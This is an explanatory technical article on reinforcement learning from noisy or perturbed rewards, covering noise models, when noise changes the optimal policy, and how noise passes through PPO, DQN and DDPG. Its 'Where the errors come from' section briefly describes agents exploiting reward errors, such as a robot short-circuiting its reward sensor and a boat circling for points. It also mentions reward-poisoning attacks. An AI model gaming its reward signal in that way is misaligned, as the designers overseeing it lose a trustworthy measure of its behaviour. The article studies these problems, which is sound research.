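# Reinforcement learning from noisy or perturbed rewards: correction methods and the comparative evidence on PPO, DQN and DDPG

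## What is a perturbed reward?

OpenAI's introductory course *Spinning Up in Deep RL* defines reinforcement learning as teaching software to solve tasks by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to act in ways that increase it. A perturbed reward, or noisy reward, differs from the one the designer meant the agent to get. This can happen when a sensor misreads, a human grader misjudges or somebody tampers with the signal, and the agent then learns from the wrong number. Most of the experiments that later work builds on date from 2018 to 2020. Researchers returned to the subject in 2025 and 2026, by which time language models were also learning from graders that make mistakes.

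### The setting in one small task

CartPole is a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole balanced on top of it. At each time step the agent receives the state $s$, which consists of four numbers. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide to Gymnasium, a library of such tasks, lists them as the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent then picks an action $a$, which is to push the cart left or right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, every step earns a reward $r$ of +1, including the last. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in the older version).

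A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so a policy that keeps the pole up for 200 steps has a return of 200. Most algorithms count distant rewards for less, by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return over the same 200 steps is about 86.6. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$. An upright pole and a pole at 11 degrees and falling both give a reward of +1 at the current step, but their values differ greatly. Learning largely consists of estimating these expected sums from individual rewards, so errors in the rewards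 affect the estimates.

States, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the field. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, add a channel between the environment and the agent and write the result as $\langle \mathcal S, \mathcal A, \mathcal R, C, \mathcal P, \gamma \rangle$, where $\mathcal P$ holds the transition probabilities and $C$ describes the channel. The environment produces the true reward $r$, the channel turns it into the perturbed reward $\tilde r$, and the agent learns from $\tilde r$ alone. The goal stays where it was. In the formulation of Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, the best policy is still the one that maximises the true rewards, which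 the agent never receives:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

A trained policy's clean return is the sum of the true rewards it earns, and it is the figure to look for in any experiment on reward noise. Suppose a noise channel turns 30% of CartPole's +1 rewards into −1. A policy that balances the pole for all 200 steps then has a clean return of 200 but an observed return of about 80 (140 readings of +1 and 60 of −1). Experimenters can compute the clean return because they work in simulators and add the noise themselves, but they usually couldn't compute it for a real robot with a faulty sensor.

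"True" here refers to what the designer wants, which more than one reward scheme can express. The Farama Foundation's *cart pole* page describes an optional setting that gives a reward of 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the episode terminates, instead of the default +1 per step. Both schemes favour keeping the pole up, but noise affects them very differently. A reading lost under the +1 scheme is one of hundreds, whereas losing the single −1 removes the only evidence that the agent failed.

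A reward can be random without being perturbed. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish stochastic rewards, which the environment draws at random, from corrupted rewards, where the number the agent receives does not match the true reward. A slot machine that pays out once in twenty pulls gives stochastic rewards, but they are not corrupted, because the agent receives the correct payout on every pull.

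### Where the errors come from

Wang and colleagues note that temperature and lighting affect a robot's sensors, and the reward inherits the resulting error. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give a more serious example, in which a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Unlike random fluctuations in a thermometer, this error recurs whenever the robot returns to the shower, so an agent that maximises its readings will go back.

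Human teachers disagree with one another and sometimes do not respond at all. Romoff and colleagues simulate an inattentive teacher by deleting rewards at random. In recommendation systems, the reward is often a click, a purchase or the time a user spends on a page, none of which the user intends as a grade. *On Training in Imagination*, a 2026 work on learning inside a simulated model of the environment, notes that practitioners can often pay for cleaner rewards, for instance by averaging the ratings of several annotators.

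Automatic graders are now a common source of reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer. A vision-based judge decides whether the agent completed the task, and the paper treats this verdict as a noisy yes-or-no reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses language models that learn from unreliable automatic checks of their answers. A check can run as intended and still be wrong because the answer key is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests this case by varying the share of incorrect annotations.

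The reward function itself can also be wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. They count this as reward corruption, even though no instrument failed, because the designer wanted the boat to win.

Finally, someone may alter the reward on purpose. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions training on an untrusted simulator, where an outsider can access the reward channel directly.

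All of these errors affect only the reward. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, separates reward disturbances, $\tilde r_t = D_r(r_t)$, from disturbances to the state the agent observes, the action it takes and the environment's dynamics.

### Noise models, from mild to general

Errors in a reward channel can include bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging many observations, $\mathbb E[\tilde r \mid r] - r$. Variance measures the scatter around that average, and averaging $n$ independent observations divides it by $n$. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a test of each. One test adds a new random number to the reward at every query, so the same action returns a different reward each time. The other adds the same bump to the reward in one region of the action space on every query.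 Averaging a thousand queries reduces the standard deviation of the random noise about 32-fold but doesn't change the bump.

The mildest model in common use is zero-mean additive noise, which has variance and no bias:

$$\tilde r = r + \psi, \qquad \psi \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

With $r = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, four readings might be 1.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. The average of a hundred such readings has a typical error of 0.04. Romoff and colleagues used this model, with $\sigma$ up to 0.4, to imitate sensor noise on simulated robots. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that independent zero-mean noise increases the variance of the updates in REINFORCE, an early algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, but leaves the updates correct on average.

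Romoff and colleagues also tried random replacement, in which the channel sometimes discards the reward and substitutes a uniform draw:

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} \psi \sim U(-1,1) & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \\ r & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a true reward of 1 becomes 0.6 on average, and a true reward of −0.5 becomes −0.3. This channel is biased because it pulls every reward towards zero, but it keeps rewards in the same order. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with draws from the task's whole reward range, which pulls rewards towards the middle of that range instead.

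Many rewards have only two values, a high one $r_+$ and a low one $r_-$, and the natural error is a flip. Wang and colleagues describe flips with two noise rates:

$$e_+ = \mathbb P(\tilde r = r_- \mid r = r_+), \qquad e_- = \mathbb P(\tilde r = r_+ \mid r = r_-)$$

For an automatic grader, $e_+$ is the share of good work that it fails and $e_-$ is the share of bad work that it passes. If good work should earn 1 and bad work 0, with $e_+ = 0.3$ and $e_- = 0.1$, then on average good work earns 0.7 and bad work earns 0.1. The gap between them falls from 1 to 0.6, which is $1 - e_+ - e_-$. In CartPole the true reward is always +1, so Wang and colleagues introduced −1 as an erroneous reward, and only $e_+$ has any effect.

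With $M$ reward levels $R_0, \dots, R_{M-1}$, the flip rates become a table, the confusion matrix $C$. Its entries are

$$c_{j,k} = \mathbb P(\tilde r = R_k \mid r = R_j)$$

and each row adds up to 1. Take the levels −1, 0 and 1, to which Wang and colleagues clip the rewards of their Atari video games. If the row for a true 1 is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), a true 1 averages 0.6. If the row for a true 0 is (0, 0.5, 0.5), a true 0 averages 0.5, and the two become hard to tell apart. Each row can have its own errors, which is what makes the model flexible, and anyone who knows $C$ can often invert it to remove the bias.

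Continuous rewards need an extra step. Wang and colleagues cut the reward of Pendulum, a task in which the agent holds a pendulum upright for rewards between about −16.3 and 0, into 17 bands, and gave every reward in a band the same value. Chen and colleagues keep the detail within each band. Their generalised confusion matrix finds the band $y$ of the true reward, draws a new band $\tilde y$ from row $y$ of $C$, and shifts the reward by the distance between the two:

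$$\tilde r = r + \ell\,(\tilde y - y)$$

where $\ell$ is the width of a band. In a range from 0 to 3 with three bands, a true reward of 0.4 lies in band 0. If the channel draws band 2, the agent receives 2.4. Chen and colleagues prove that this scheme can match any perturbed value inside the reward range to within one band's width.

Everything so far treats equal true rewards alike, wherever they occur. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction and let the error depend on the state:

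$$\tilde r = C_s(r)$$

In the kitchen, the agent observes a true reward of 0.8 correctly. In the shower, it observes a true reward of 0 as 1 on every visit. An error rate pooled over the whole task would show a modest share of 0s misread as 1s and hide that all the misreadings occur in one place, where the agent can choose to stay. Wang and colleagues define their channel broadly enough to include this case, but for most of their analysis they assume it doesn't occur. Chen and colleagues let the noise depend only on the true reward. Everitt and colleagues use a deterministic function $C_s$ for each state. Giving each state its own confusion matrix yields a family of models that includes both the Everitt model and the ordinary matrix.

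The most general errors are ones that an opponent chooses during training. Zhang and colleagues write

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \delta_t, \qquad |\delta_t| \le \Delta$$

Zhang and colleagues use a running example of a chain of five states in which every move has a reward of −0.1 and the goal lies to the right. An attacker with $\Delta = 0.5$ can change the reward for a step to the right to −0.6 and the reward for a step to the left to +0.4. They call the attack non-adaptive if $\delta_t$ depends only on the current transition, and adaptive if the attacker also watches what the agent has learned so far and times the changes accordingly.

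Researchers limit such opponents in different ways. Zhang and colleagues cap the change to each reward, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues limit the total change $\sum |r - \tilde r|$, and *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) limits the attacker to corrupting a share $\varepsilon$ of the time steps. An attack that satisfies one limit can violate another. Over 1,000 steps, changing every reward by 0.1 and changing ten rewards by 10 both give a total change of 100, but a cap of 0.5 per step permits only the first attack, and a 1% limit on corrupted steps permits only the second.

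Notation also varies between papers. Everitt and colleagues write $\hat r$ for the observed reward, while Wang and colleagues use it for a corrected reward, which estimates the true reward and is given to the agent in place of $\tilde r$.

### The noise rate $\omega$ is not one scale

Experiments usually report the amount of noise as a single number, the noise rate $\omega$. Wang and colleagues define it through

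$$C = (1-\omega)\,I + \omega N$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every reward alone, and $N$ is a matrix of pure noise. What $\omega$ means therefore depends on $N$ and on the number of levels. In their symmetric setting $N$ mirrors the levels, so the best reward turns into the worst and the second best into the second worst. With CartPole's two levels this is a sign flip. With Pendulum's 17 levels, 0 becomes −16, and the middle level, −8, stays correct at any $\omega$. They also use two asymmetric settings. "Rand-one" sends each level to one other level picked at random, and "rand-all" spreads it over the levels with random weights. Under rand-one, luck matters a good deal: at $\omega = 0.3$, Pendulum's best reward averages −0.3 if its partner happens to be −1, and −4.8 if it is −16.

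Chen and colleagues use $\omega$ for the share of samples that the channel moves at random to other intervals. A two-level task has only one wrong level, so this is again a flip. In a 17-level task, the errors spread over 16 wrong levels. If they spread evenly over the wrong levels in a task with $M$ levels, a true gap of 1 between two rewards shrinks on average to $1 - \omega M/(M-1)$. The table lists this result alongside those for the other channels, using $\omega$ in place of $\varepsilon$ for random replacement.

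| Channel | Average gap left from a true gap of 1, $\omega = 0.3$ | The same at $\omega = 0.7$ | Most frequent reading at $\omega = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, flip | 0.40 | −0.40 | the wrong level |
| 17 levels, mirror | 0.40 | −0.40 | the mirror level |
| 17 levels, even scatter | 0.68 | 0.26 | the true level |
| Uniform replacement over a fixed range | 0.70 | 0.30 | the true reward |

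At $\omega = 0.7$, the two-level flip reverses the order of the rewards. With 17 levels and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the true level is still the most common reading, at 30% against about 4% for each wrong level. Such noise is called mode-preserving. The even spread is an idealisation, though. Chen and colleagues observe that their errors are less evenly spread with fewer intervals, which makes the true reward harder to recover.

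### PPO, DQN and DDPG

Most of the comparative evidence concerns three algorithms: PPO, DQN and DDPG. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and works with either a list of separate actions or a continuous range. It is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data the current policy has collected.

DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the Q-function with a neural network and needs a finite list of actions, such as left and right. It is off-policy, meaning it stores and reuses past experience, including experience from older versions of the policy.

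DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is for continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a motor. Like DQN, it is off-policy and learns from stored data.

Chen and colleagues picked DQN, DDPG and PPO to cover both on-policy and off-policy learning, but tested DQN on CartPole, DDPG on the pendulum task, and PPO on simulated walking and reaching robots. Wang and colleagues had divided the tasks in much the same way, except that they ran PPO on Atari games. In these studies, an $\omega$ of 0.3 therefore refers to flips between two reward levels for DQN, but to errors among 17 levels for DDPG.

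## When does reward noise change the best policy, and when does it only slow learning?

The same noise rate can leave the best policy as it was in one task and make it one of the worst in another. Much of the difference comes from averaging. Q-learning, the algorithm that DQN extends with a neural network, moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\tilde r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

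With a small $\alpha$, the estimate is a running average of many targets, so errors that average to zero cancel out and leave the mean observed reward, $\mathbb E[\tilde r]$. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the optimal Q-function. Their proof requires only that the rewards have the right mean and bounded variance, and that $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The same argument therefore covers uncorrected rewards, except that the learner ends up with the best policy for $\mathbb E[\tilde r]$. Whether noise changes the best policy depends on how $\mathbb E[\tilde r]$ varies with $r$.

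### The affine condition

Suppose the relation is a straight line with a positive slope:

$$\mathbb E[\tilde r \mid r] = a\,r + b, \qquad a > 0$$

In an episode of fixed length $T$, a policy with true return $G$ then has an average observed return of $aG + bT$. Since $bT$ is the same for every policy and multiplying by a positive $a$ preserves their order, the best policy doesn't change. In a task that never ends, the constant becomes $b/(1-\gamma)$. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses this form. Zero-mean noise meets the condition with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and random replacement with $a = 1-\varepsilon$.

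Noise can change the best policy even when it keeps the average rewards in order, because returns are sums and depend on the distances between reward levels as well as their order. For example, if a sensor reads a true reward of 2 as 0 in 30% of cases but reads 0 and 1 correctly, the observed rewards for the true levels 0, 1 and 2 average 0, 1 and 1.4. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step, while another earns 2 on two steps out of three and 0 on the third. The second policy has the higher true average, 1.33, but its observed average is only 0.93, so the first policy looks better under the noisy rewards.

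Small departures from the line cause a limited loss of true return. If $\mathbb E[\tilde r]$ differs from $ar+b$ by at most $\delta$ per step, each policy's expected observed return over $T$ steps is within $\delta T$ of its value under the exact linear relation, and the policy with the highest expected observed return falls short of the best true return by at most $2\delta T/a$. With $\delta = 0.01$, $T = 200$ and $a = 0.5$, that bound is 8.

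Some errors that depend on the state are also harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies. One is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. These terms cancel along a trajectory, except for a constant that depends on the starting state. Another change moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that, among transition-based changes, only potential shaping and positive affine changes are safe without further assumptions about the task. A sensor fault would match potential shaping only by coincidence,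 so the affine condition is the one to check for accidental noise.

### How much evenly spread noise it takes

Suppose errors spread evenly over the $M-1$ wrong levels, and let $\bar R$ be the mean of all $M$ levels. The wrong levels add up to $M\bar R - r$, so

$$\mathbb E[\tilde r \mid r] = (1-\omega)\,r + \frac{\omega}{M-1}\,(M\bar R - r) = a\,r + (1-a)\,\bar R, \qquad a = 1 - \frac{\omega M}{M-1}$$

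This noise always makes the expected observed reward an affine function of the true reward, pulling every reward towards the middle level. The slope is positive while $\omega < (M-1)/M$. When $\omega = (M-1)/M$, all readings are equally likely, so the observed reward carries no information about the true reward. Above that rate, the order of the expected rewards reverses.

| Levels $M$ | Slope reaches zero at $\omega$ = | Slope at $\omega = 0.3$ | at $0.5$ | at $0.7$ | at $0.9$ |
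|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Chen and colleagues tested 6, 10 and 16 reward levels with $\omega$ up to 0.7, Pendulum's 17 levels up to 0.9, and CartPole's two levels only up to 0.4. If the errors had been spread evenly, the slope would have been positive in all these tests. The researchers chose their noise model because it can change the optimal policy. Uneven errors can cause such a change, but a high $\omega$ alone doesn't show that they did.

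Uneven errors lower the error rate at which noise changes the best policy. Under the mirror noise of Wang and colleagues, the average observed reward is a linear function of the true reward for any number of levels, with a slope of $1-2\omega$ that reaches zero at $\omega = 0.5$. Other error patterns make the relationship nonlinear. Suppose the levels are 0, 1 and 2, and a wrong reading always turns 2 into 0, 1 into 2 and 0 into 1. The average reading is $2(1-\omega)$ for a true 2 and $1+\omega$ for a true 1, so above $\omega = 1/3$ the learner ranks the second-best level first. At $\omega = 0.4$ the true level is still the most common reading, at 60%, so noise can mislead a learner that averages rewards even when it preserves the mode.

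Errors in one direction change the best policy in some cases but not others. A sensor that drops every kind of reward to 0 with the same probability $p$ only shrinks the scale, to $a = 1-p$. The sensor in the earlier example, which lost only the 2s, changed the best policy at an error rate of 30%. With two reward levels, the average observed reward is always a straight-line function of the true reward, because any two points lie on a line. In episodes of fixed length, only the sign of $1 - e_+ - e_-$ then affects which policy is best.

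### Episodes that end early

The constant $b$ drops out only if every policy collects it equally often. When the agent's behaviour decides how long an episode lasts, the average observed return is

$$a\,\mathbb E[G] + b\,\mathbb E[T]$$

and a positive $b$ favours long episodes while a negative one favours short ones. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. A noisy channel adds $b$ to the steps before the end but nothing after it, so the shift isn't constant across the whole task.

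*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a minimal case in which adding a constant to every reward reverses the best policy. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. The best policy is to keep alternating in the version where every reward is +1, and to end the episode as soon as possible in the version where every reward is −1.

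Kostrikov and colleagues found the problem in imitation learning, where a network learns a reward from an expert's behaviour. In their example, the expert reaches the goal in two steps. With a learned reward that is never negative and $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route has a return of about 0.77, compared with about 1.06 for going back and forth once before finishing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the reverse, termination bias, in which an agent with only negative rewards ends the episode as soon as it can.

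Among the robot tasks of Chen and colleagues, Hopper and Walker2d end when the robot reaches an unhealthy position, such as upside down, while HalfCheetah and Reacher always run to the step limit. The reward shift can therefore change the best policy in Hopper and Walker2d but not in the other two. It can also change the best policy in CartPole, where DQN is usually tested, but not in Pendulum, where DDPG is usually tested, because Pendulum episodes have a fixed length. Differences between DQN's scores on CartPole and DDPG's on Pendulum may therefore reflect the tasks as well as the algorithms.

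### CartPole in full

If the channel flips CartPole's +1 rewards to −1 with probability $\omega$, the average observed reward per step is

$$(1-\omega)(+1) + \omega(-1) = 1 - 2\omega$$

and an episode of $T$ steps has an average observed return of $(1-2\omega)T$. Below $\omega = 0.5$ this grows with $T$, so keeping the pole up is still best. At 0.5 every policy averages 0 and the rewards teach nothing.

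At $\omega = 0.7$, the observed reward averages −0.4 per step. Balancing for 200 steps therefore gives an average observed return of −80, while deliberately tipping the pole can end the episode in about ten steps, for a return of −4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are about −34.6 and −3.8, so dropping the pole as quickly as possible is still optimal under the observed rewards. More data only reinforces this policy. The DQN agents of Wang and colleagues averaged 17 steps at this noise rate, close to what deliberate failure would produce.

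The threshold of 0.5 depends on the experimenters' choice of −1 as the erroneous reading. The last row of the table uses CartPole's optional reward scheme, where noise flips the reward between its two values.

| True reward | Erroneous reading | Average observed reward of an ordinary step | Failing at once becomes best above $\omega$ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per step | 0 | $1-\omega$ | never |
| +1 per step | −1 | $1-2\omega$ | 0.50 |
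| +1 per step | −3 | $1-4\omega$ | 0.25 |
| 0 per step, −1 for falling | the other value | $-\omega$ | about 0.005 |

In the last case, balancing for 200 steps has an average observed return of $-200\omega$. Falling on the tenth step gives an average of $-9\omega$ from the ordinary steps and $-(1-\omega)$ from the fall, for a total of $-(1+8\omega)$. The two returns are equal at $\omega = 1/192$. The slope there is still 0.99, so nearly all of the harm comes from $b$, a tiny false penalty that applies 200 times if the agent succeeds and nine times if it fails. The same task can therefore tolerate an error rate of almost 50% under one reward scheme but only about 0.5% under another.

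### What averaging costs

When the affine condition holds and episodes have a fixed length, the agent can in principle learn the right policy, but it needs more data. Suppose two actions have true rewards that differ by $g$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ readings of each, the observed averages differ by about $ag$, with a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the difference to be twice its standard error, which picks the better action about 98% of the time, the agent needs

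$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{a^2 g^2}$$

readings of each action. For $g = 0.1$ and $a = 1$, that is 128 readings at $\sigma = 0.4$, the most that Romoff and colleagues used, and 3,200 at $\sigma = 2$, the most that Chen and colleagues used.

Flips also shrink the gap, so the number of readings needed to detect it rises steeply near the threshold. Telling a true +1 from a true −1 takes 11 readings of each at $\omega = 0.3$, 198 at 0.45 and about 5,000 at 0.49. Wang and colleagues derive the same $1/a^2$ growth in an upper bound for Q-learning with corrected two-level rewards. A training run of ordinary length may therefore fail at $\omega = 0.49$ just as it would at 0.51, although only $\omega = 0.51$ changes the best policy.

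Noise also accumulates over an episode. Independent errors with $\sigma = 1$ at each step add up to a standard deviation of 14 over 200 steps and 45 over 2,000, since the standard deviation grows with the square root of the episode length. A bias of 0.1 per step grows in proportion to the length, reaching 20 over 200 steps and 200 over 2,000. If an agent compares two policies by their total returns over 200 steps and the true difference is 1, it needs 1,600 episodes of each to account for this reward noise alone.

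Even when $b$ leaves the best policy unchanged, it can slow learning. Evenly spread errors at $\omega = 0.3$ shift Pendulum's rewards by −2.55 per step, which lowers the value of every starting state by about 221 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The network has to learn this offset along with the much smaller differences between actions. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Reward Centering* with three states whose values at $\gamma = 0.99$ are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the average reward changes these to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. They found that standard methods did much worse when a problem's rewards were shifted by a constant, while methods that subtract a running average were unaffected. Their results are for tasks without episodes, where subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy.

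### Heavy-tailed rewards

These sample counts all assume that the noise has finite variance. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) considers rewards that have a finite mean but take extreme values so often that their variance may be infinite. It requires only a finite moment of order $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and gives financial prices and network routing times as examples.

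For ordinary noise, four times as many readings halve the error of an average. Zhuang and Sui's experiments use a symmetric distribution with tail parameter 1.1, for which the scatter of the average shrinks only as $n^{-1/11}$, so halving it takes 2,048 times as many readings. This noise is unbiased and satisfies the affine condition, but plain averaging does little to reduce its effect.

Heavy-tailed reward noise also affects how an agent explores. UCRL2, a standard algorithm for small tasks, keeps a confidence interval around each estimate and acts on the most favourable values inside it. Zhuang and Sui show that under heavy tails, valid intervals around a plain average become so wide over time that the algorithm ends up acting at random. If it keeps the narrow intervals meant for ordinary noise, it may settle early on a poor policy.

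They replace the average with one of two more robust estimates. The truncated mean sets readings beyond a limit to 0, and the limit rises as data accumulate. The median of means splits the readings into blocks, averages each block and takes the median. For the blocks (1.1, 0.8, 1.2), (0.9, 1.0, 95) and (1.0, 0.7, 1.3), the plain average is 11.4, but the block averages are 1.03, 32.3 and 1.0, so the median of means is 1.03.

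Better estimates don't entirely remove the effect of the noise. Zhuang and Sui prove that in the worst case any algorithm's regret, its total shortfall against the best policy, grows at least as fast as $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ over $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 1$ this bound is the usual $\sqrt{T}$, but with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is $T^{0.91}$, close to losing a constant amount per step. The regret of their own algorithms grows at the same rate in $T$. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) extends the analysis to large tasks with a linear structure and again finds matching upper and lower bounds.

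Zhuang and Sui also added truncation to DQN and tested it with heavy-tailed noise and 24 random seeds on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. The truncated version quickly reached a near-optimal policy, while DQN with no clipping and DQN with rewards clipped to between −5 and 5 both got stuck. They tuned the truncation and clipping limits, which requires some way of judging the results. Truncation could also discard a true reward that is large and rare, at least until the limit has risen far enough.

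### Does mild noise help exploration?

Several researchers have seen agents do better with a little reward noise than with none. Wang and colleagues found that agents with corrected rewards sometimes learned faster than agents with true ones, and conjectured that the leftover randomness acts as extra exploration. Chen and colleagues make a similar remark about PPO in Hopper, where its clean return rose from 2,123 without noise to about 2,700 at $\omega = 0.1$. The same noise lowered PPO's score in their other three robot tasks.

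A random reward can plausibly help an agent stuck with a mediocre policy by leading it to try something else. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020) used occasional random bonuses to do this. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly by adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to the reward and reducing the noise to zero during training. The paper applied this method to PPO and to SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy method for continuous actions, on nine simulated robot tasks, each in a frequent-reward and a sparse-reward version.

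With noise, PPO and SAC both improved on every task, averaged over five seeds. On a sparse-reward task in which a robot pushes a block to a target, PPO's score rose from 0 to 40 and SAC's from 0 to 76. In a version of MountainCar that penalises force, plain SAC learned to apply none, while SAC with noise found the goal. Ma and colleagues also prove that noisy targets make a network's outputs more varied after a training step, and they extend this result to the states the agent visits. More varied behaviour isn't necessarily better, so the evidence that noise helps comes from the experiments.

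Other causes could produce similar gains when the noise is biased. Sun and colleagues show that lowering all rewards by a constant is equivalent to starting a value-based learner with higher value estimates. Each action the agent tries then turns out worse than expected, so untried actions look better. Reward flips in CartPole lower the average reward, so this shift could explain some of their effect on DQN. The shift can't explain the gains from corrected rewards when the error rates are known, because those rewards average out to the true ones. Biased noise in Hopper could also change the incentive to stay upright, but PPO also scored about 2,700 there with zero-mean Gaussian noise.

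Plain PPO's low score in Hopper without noise may be the anomaly. In Chen and colleagues' noise-free runs, two methods that replace the reward with a learned prediction scored 2,689 and 2,754. Plain PPO may tend to get stuck in this task, in which case many kinds of disturbance could help it escape.

The best evidence for the exploration hypothesis comes from Ma and colleagues, but the noise in their experiments fades on a schedule. They report that too much noise can misdirect the agent and destabilise training, and that the method struggles when rewards are extremely sparse. A faulty sensor or grader, by contrast, keeps making errors until training ends, and those errors may not average to zero.

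## How does reward noise pass through the updates of PPO, DQN and DDPG?

All three algorithms train a network to predict future rewards, so an error in $\tilde r$ affects more than the step on which it occurs. DQN picks its actions directly from the predictions. DDPG trains a second network to find actions with high predictions. PPO mainly uses the predictions as a baseline for the rewards it has just collected. These differences affect how much zero-mean noise averages out and whether some of it turns into bias.

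### DQN and the maximum over noisy estimates

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) describe the usual set-up for Atari games. After each step, DQN stores the transition $(s, a, \tilde r, s')$ in a replay buffer, which holds the latest million. Every four steps it draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes a target for each:

$$y = \tilde r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

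DQN then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to bring $Q(s,a;\theta)$ closer to $y$. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for 10,000 steps at a time.

Noise enters the target directly through $\tilde r$, and indirectly through $Q(s',a')$, which the network learned from earlier noisy rewards. At this sampling rate, DQN uses each transition eight times on average, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) notes. The buffer stores the reward as first received, so every use of a transition contains the same error. *Approximation to Deep Q-Network by Stochastic Delay Differential Equations* (2025), an analysis that assumes normally distributed reward noise, attributes more accurate gradient estimates to replay. For reward noise, that benefit has to come from mixing different transitions from similar states, whose errors can average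 out.

The maximum also causes overestimation bias. Suppose ten actions in $s'$ are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest of the ten estimates is too high by about $1.54\sigma$ on average, so the target is too high by $1.54\gamma\sigma$. With two actions the maximum is too high by $0.56\sigma$, and with a hundred by $2.51\sigma$. The bias compounds because an inflated value at $s'$ raises the target for the state before it. If every state had the same spread of errors, the excess $B$ would satisfy $B = \gamma(B + 1.54\sigma)$, which gives $B \approx 152\sigma$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

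In practice $\sigma$ shrinks as readings accumulate. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, prove a lower bound for a small task in which one step leads to a choice among $k$ actions with normally distributed rewards. After $N$ readings of each action, Q-learning overestimates the value of that step by at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}}\cdot\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of a single reward. For ten actions the bound is about $1.03\gamma\sigma/\sqrt N$, compared with an exact value of $1.54\gamma\sigma/\sqrt N$.

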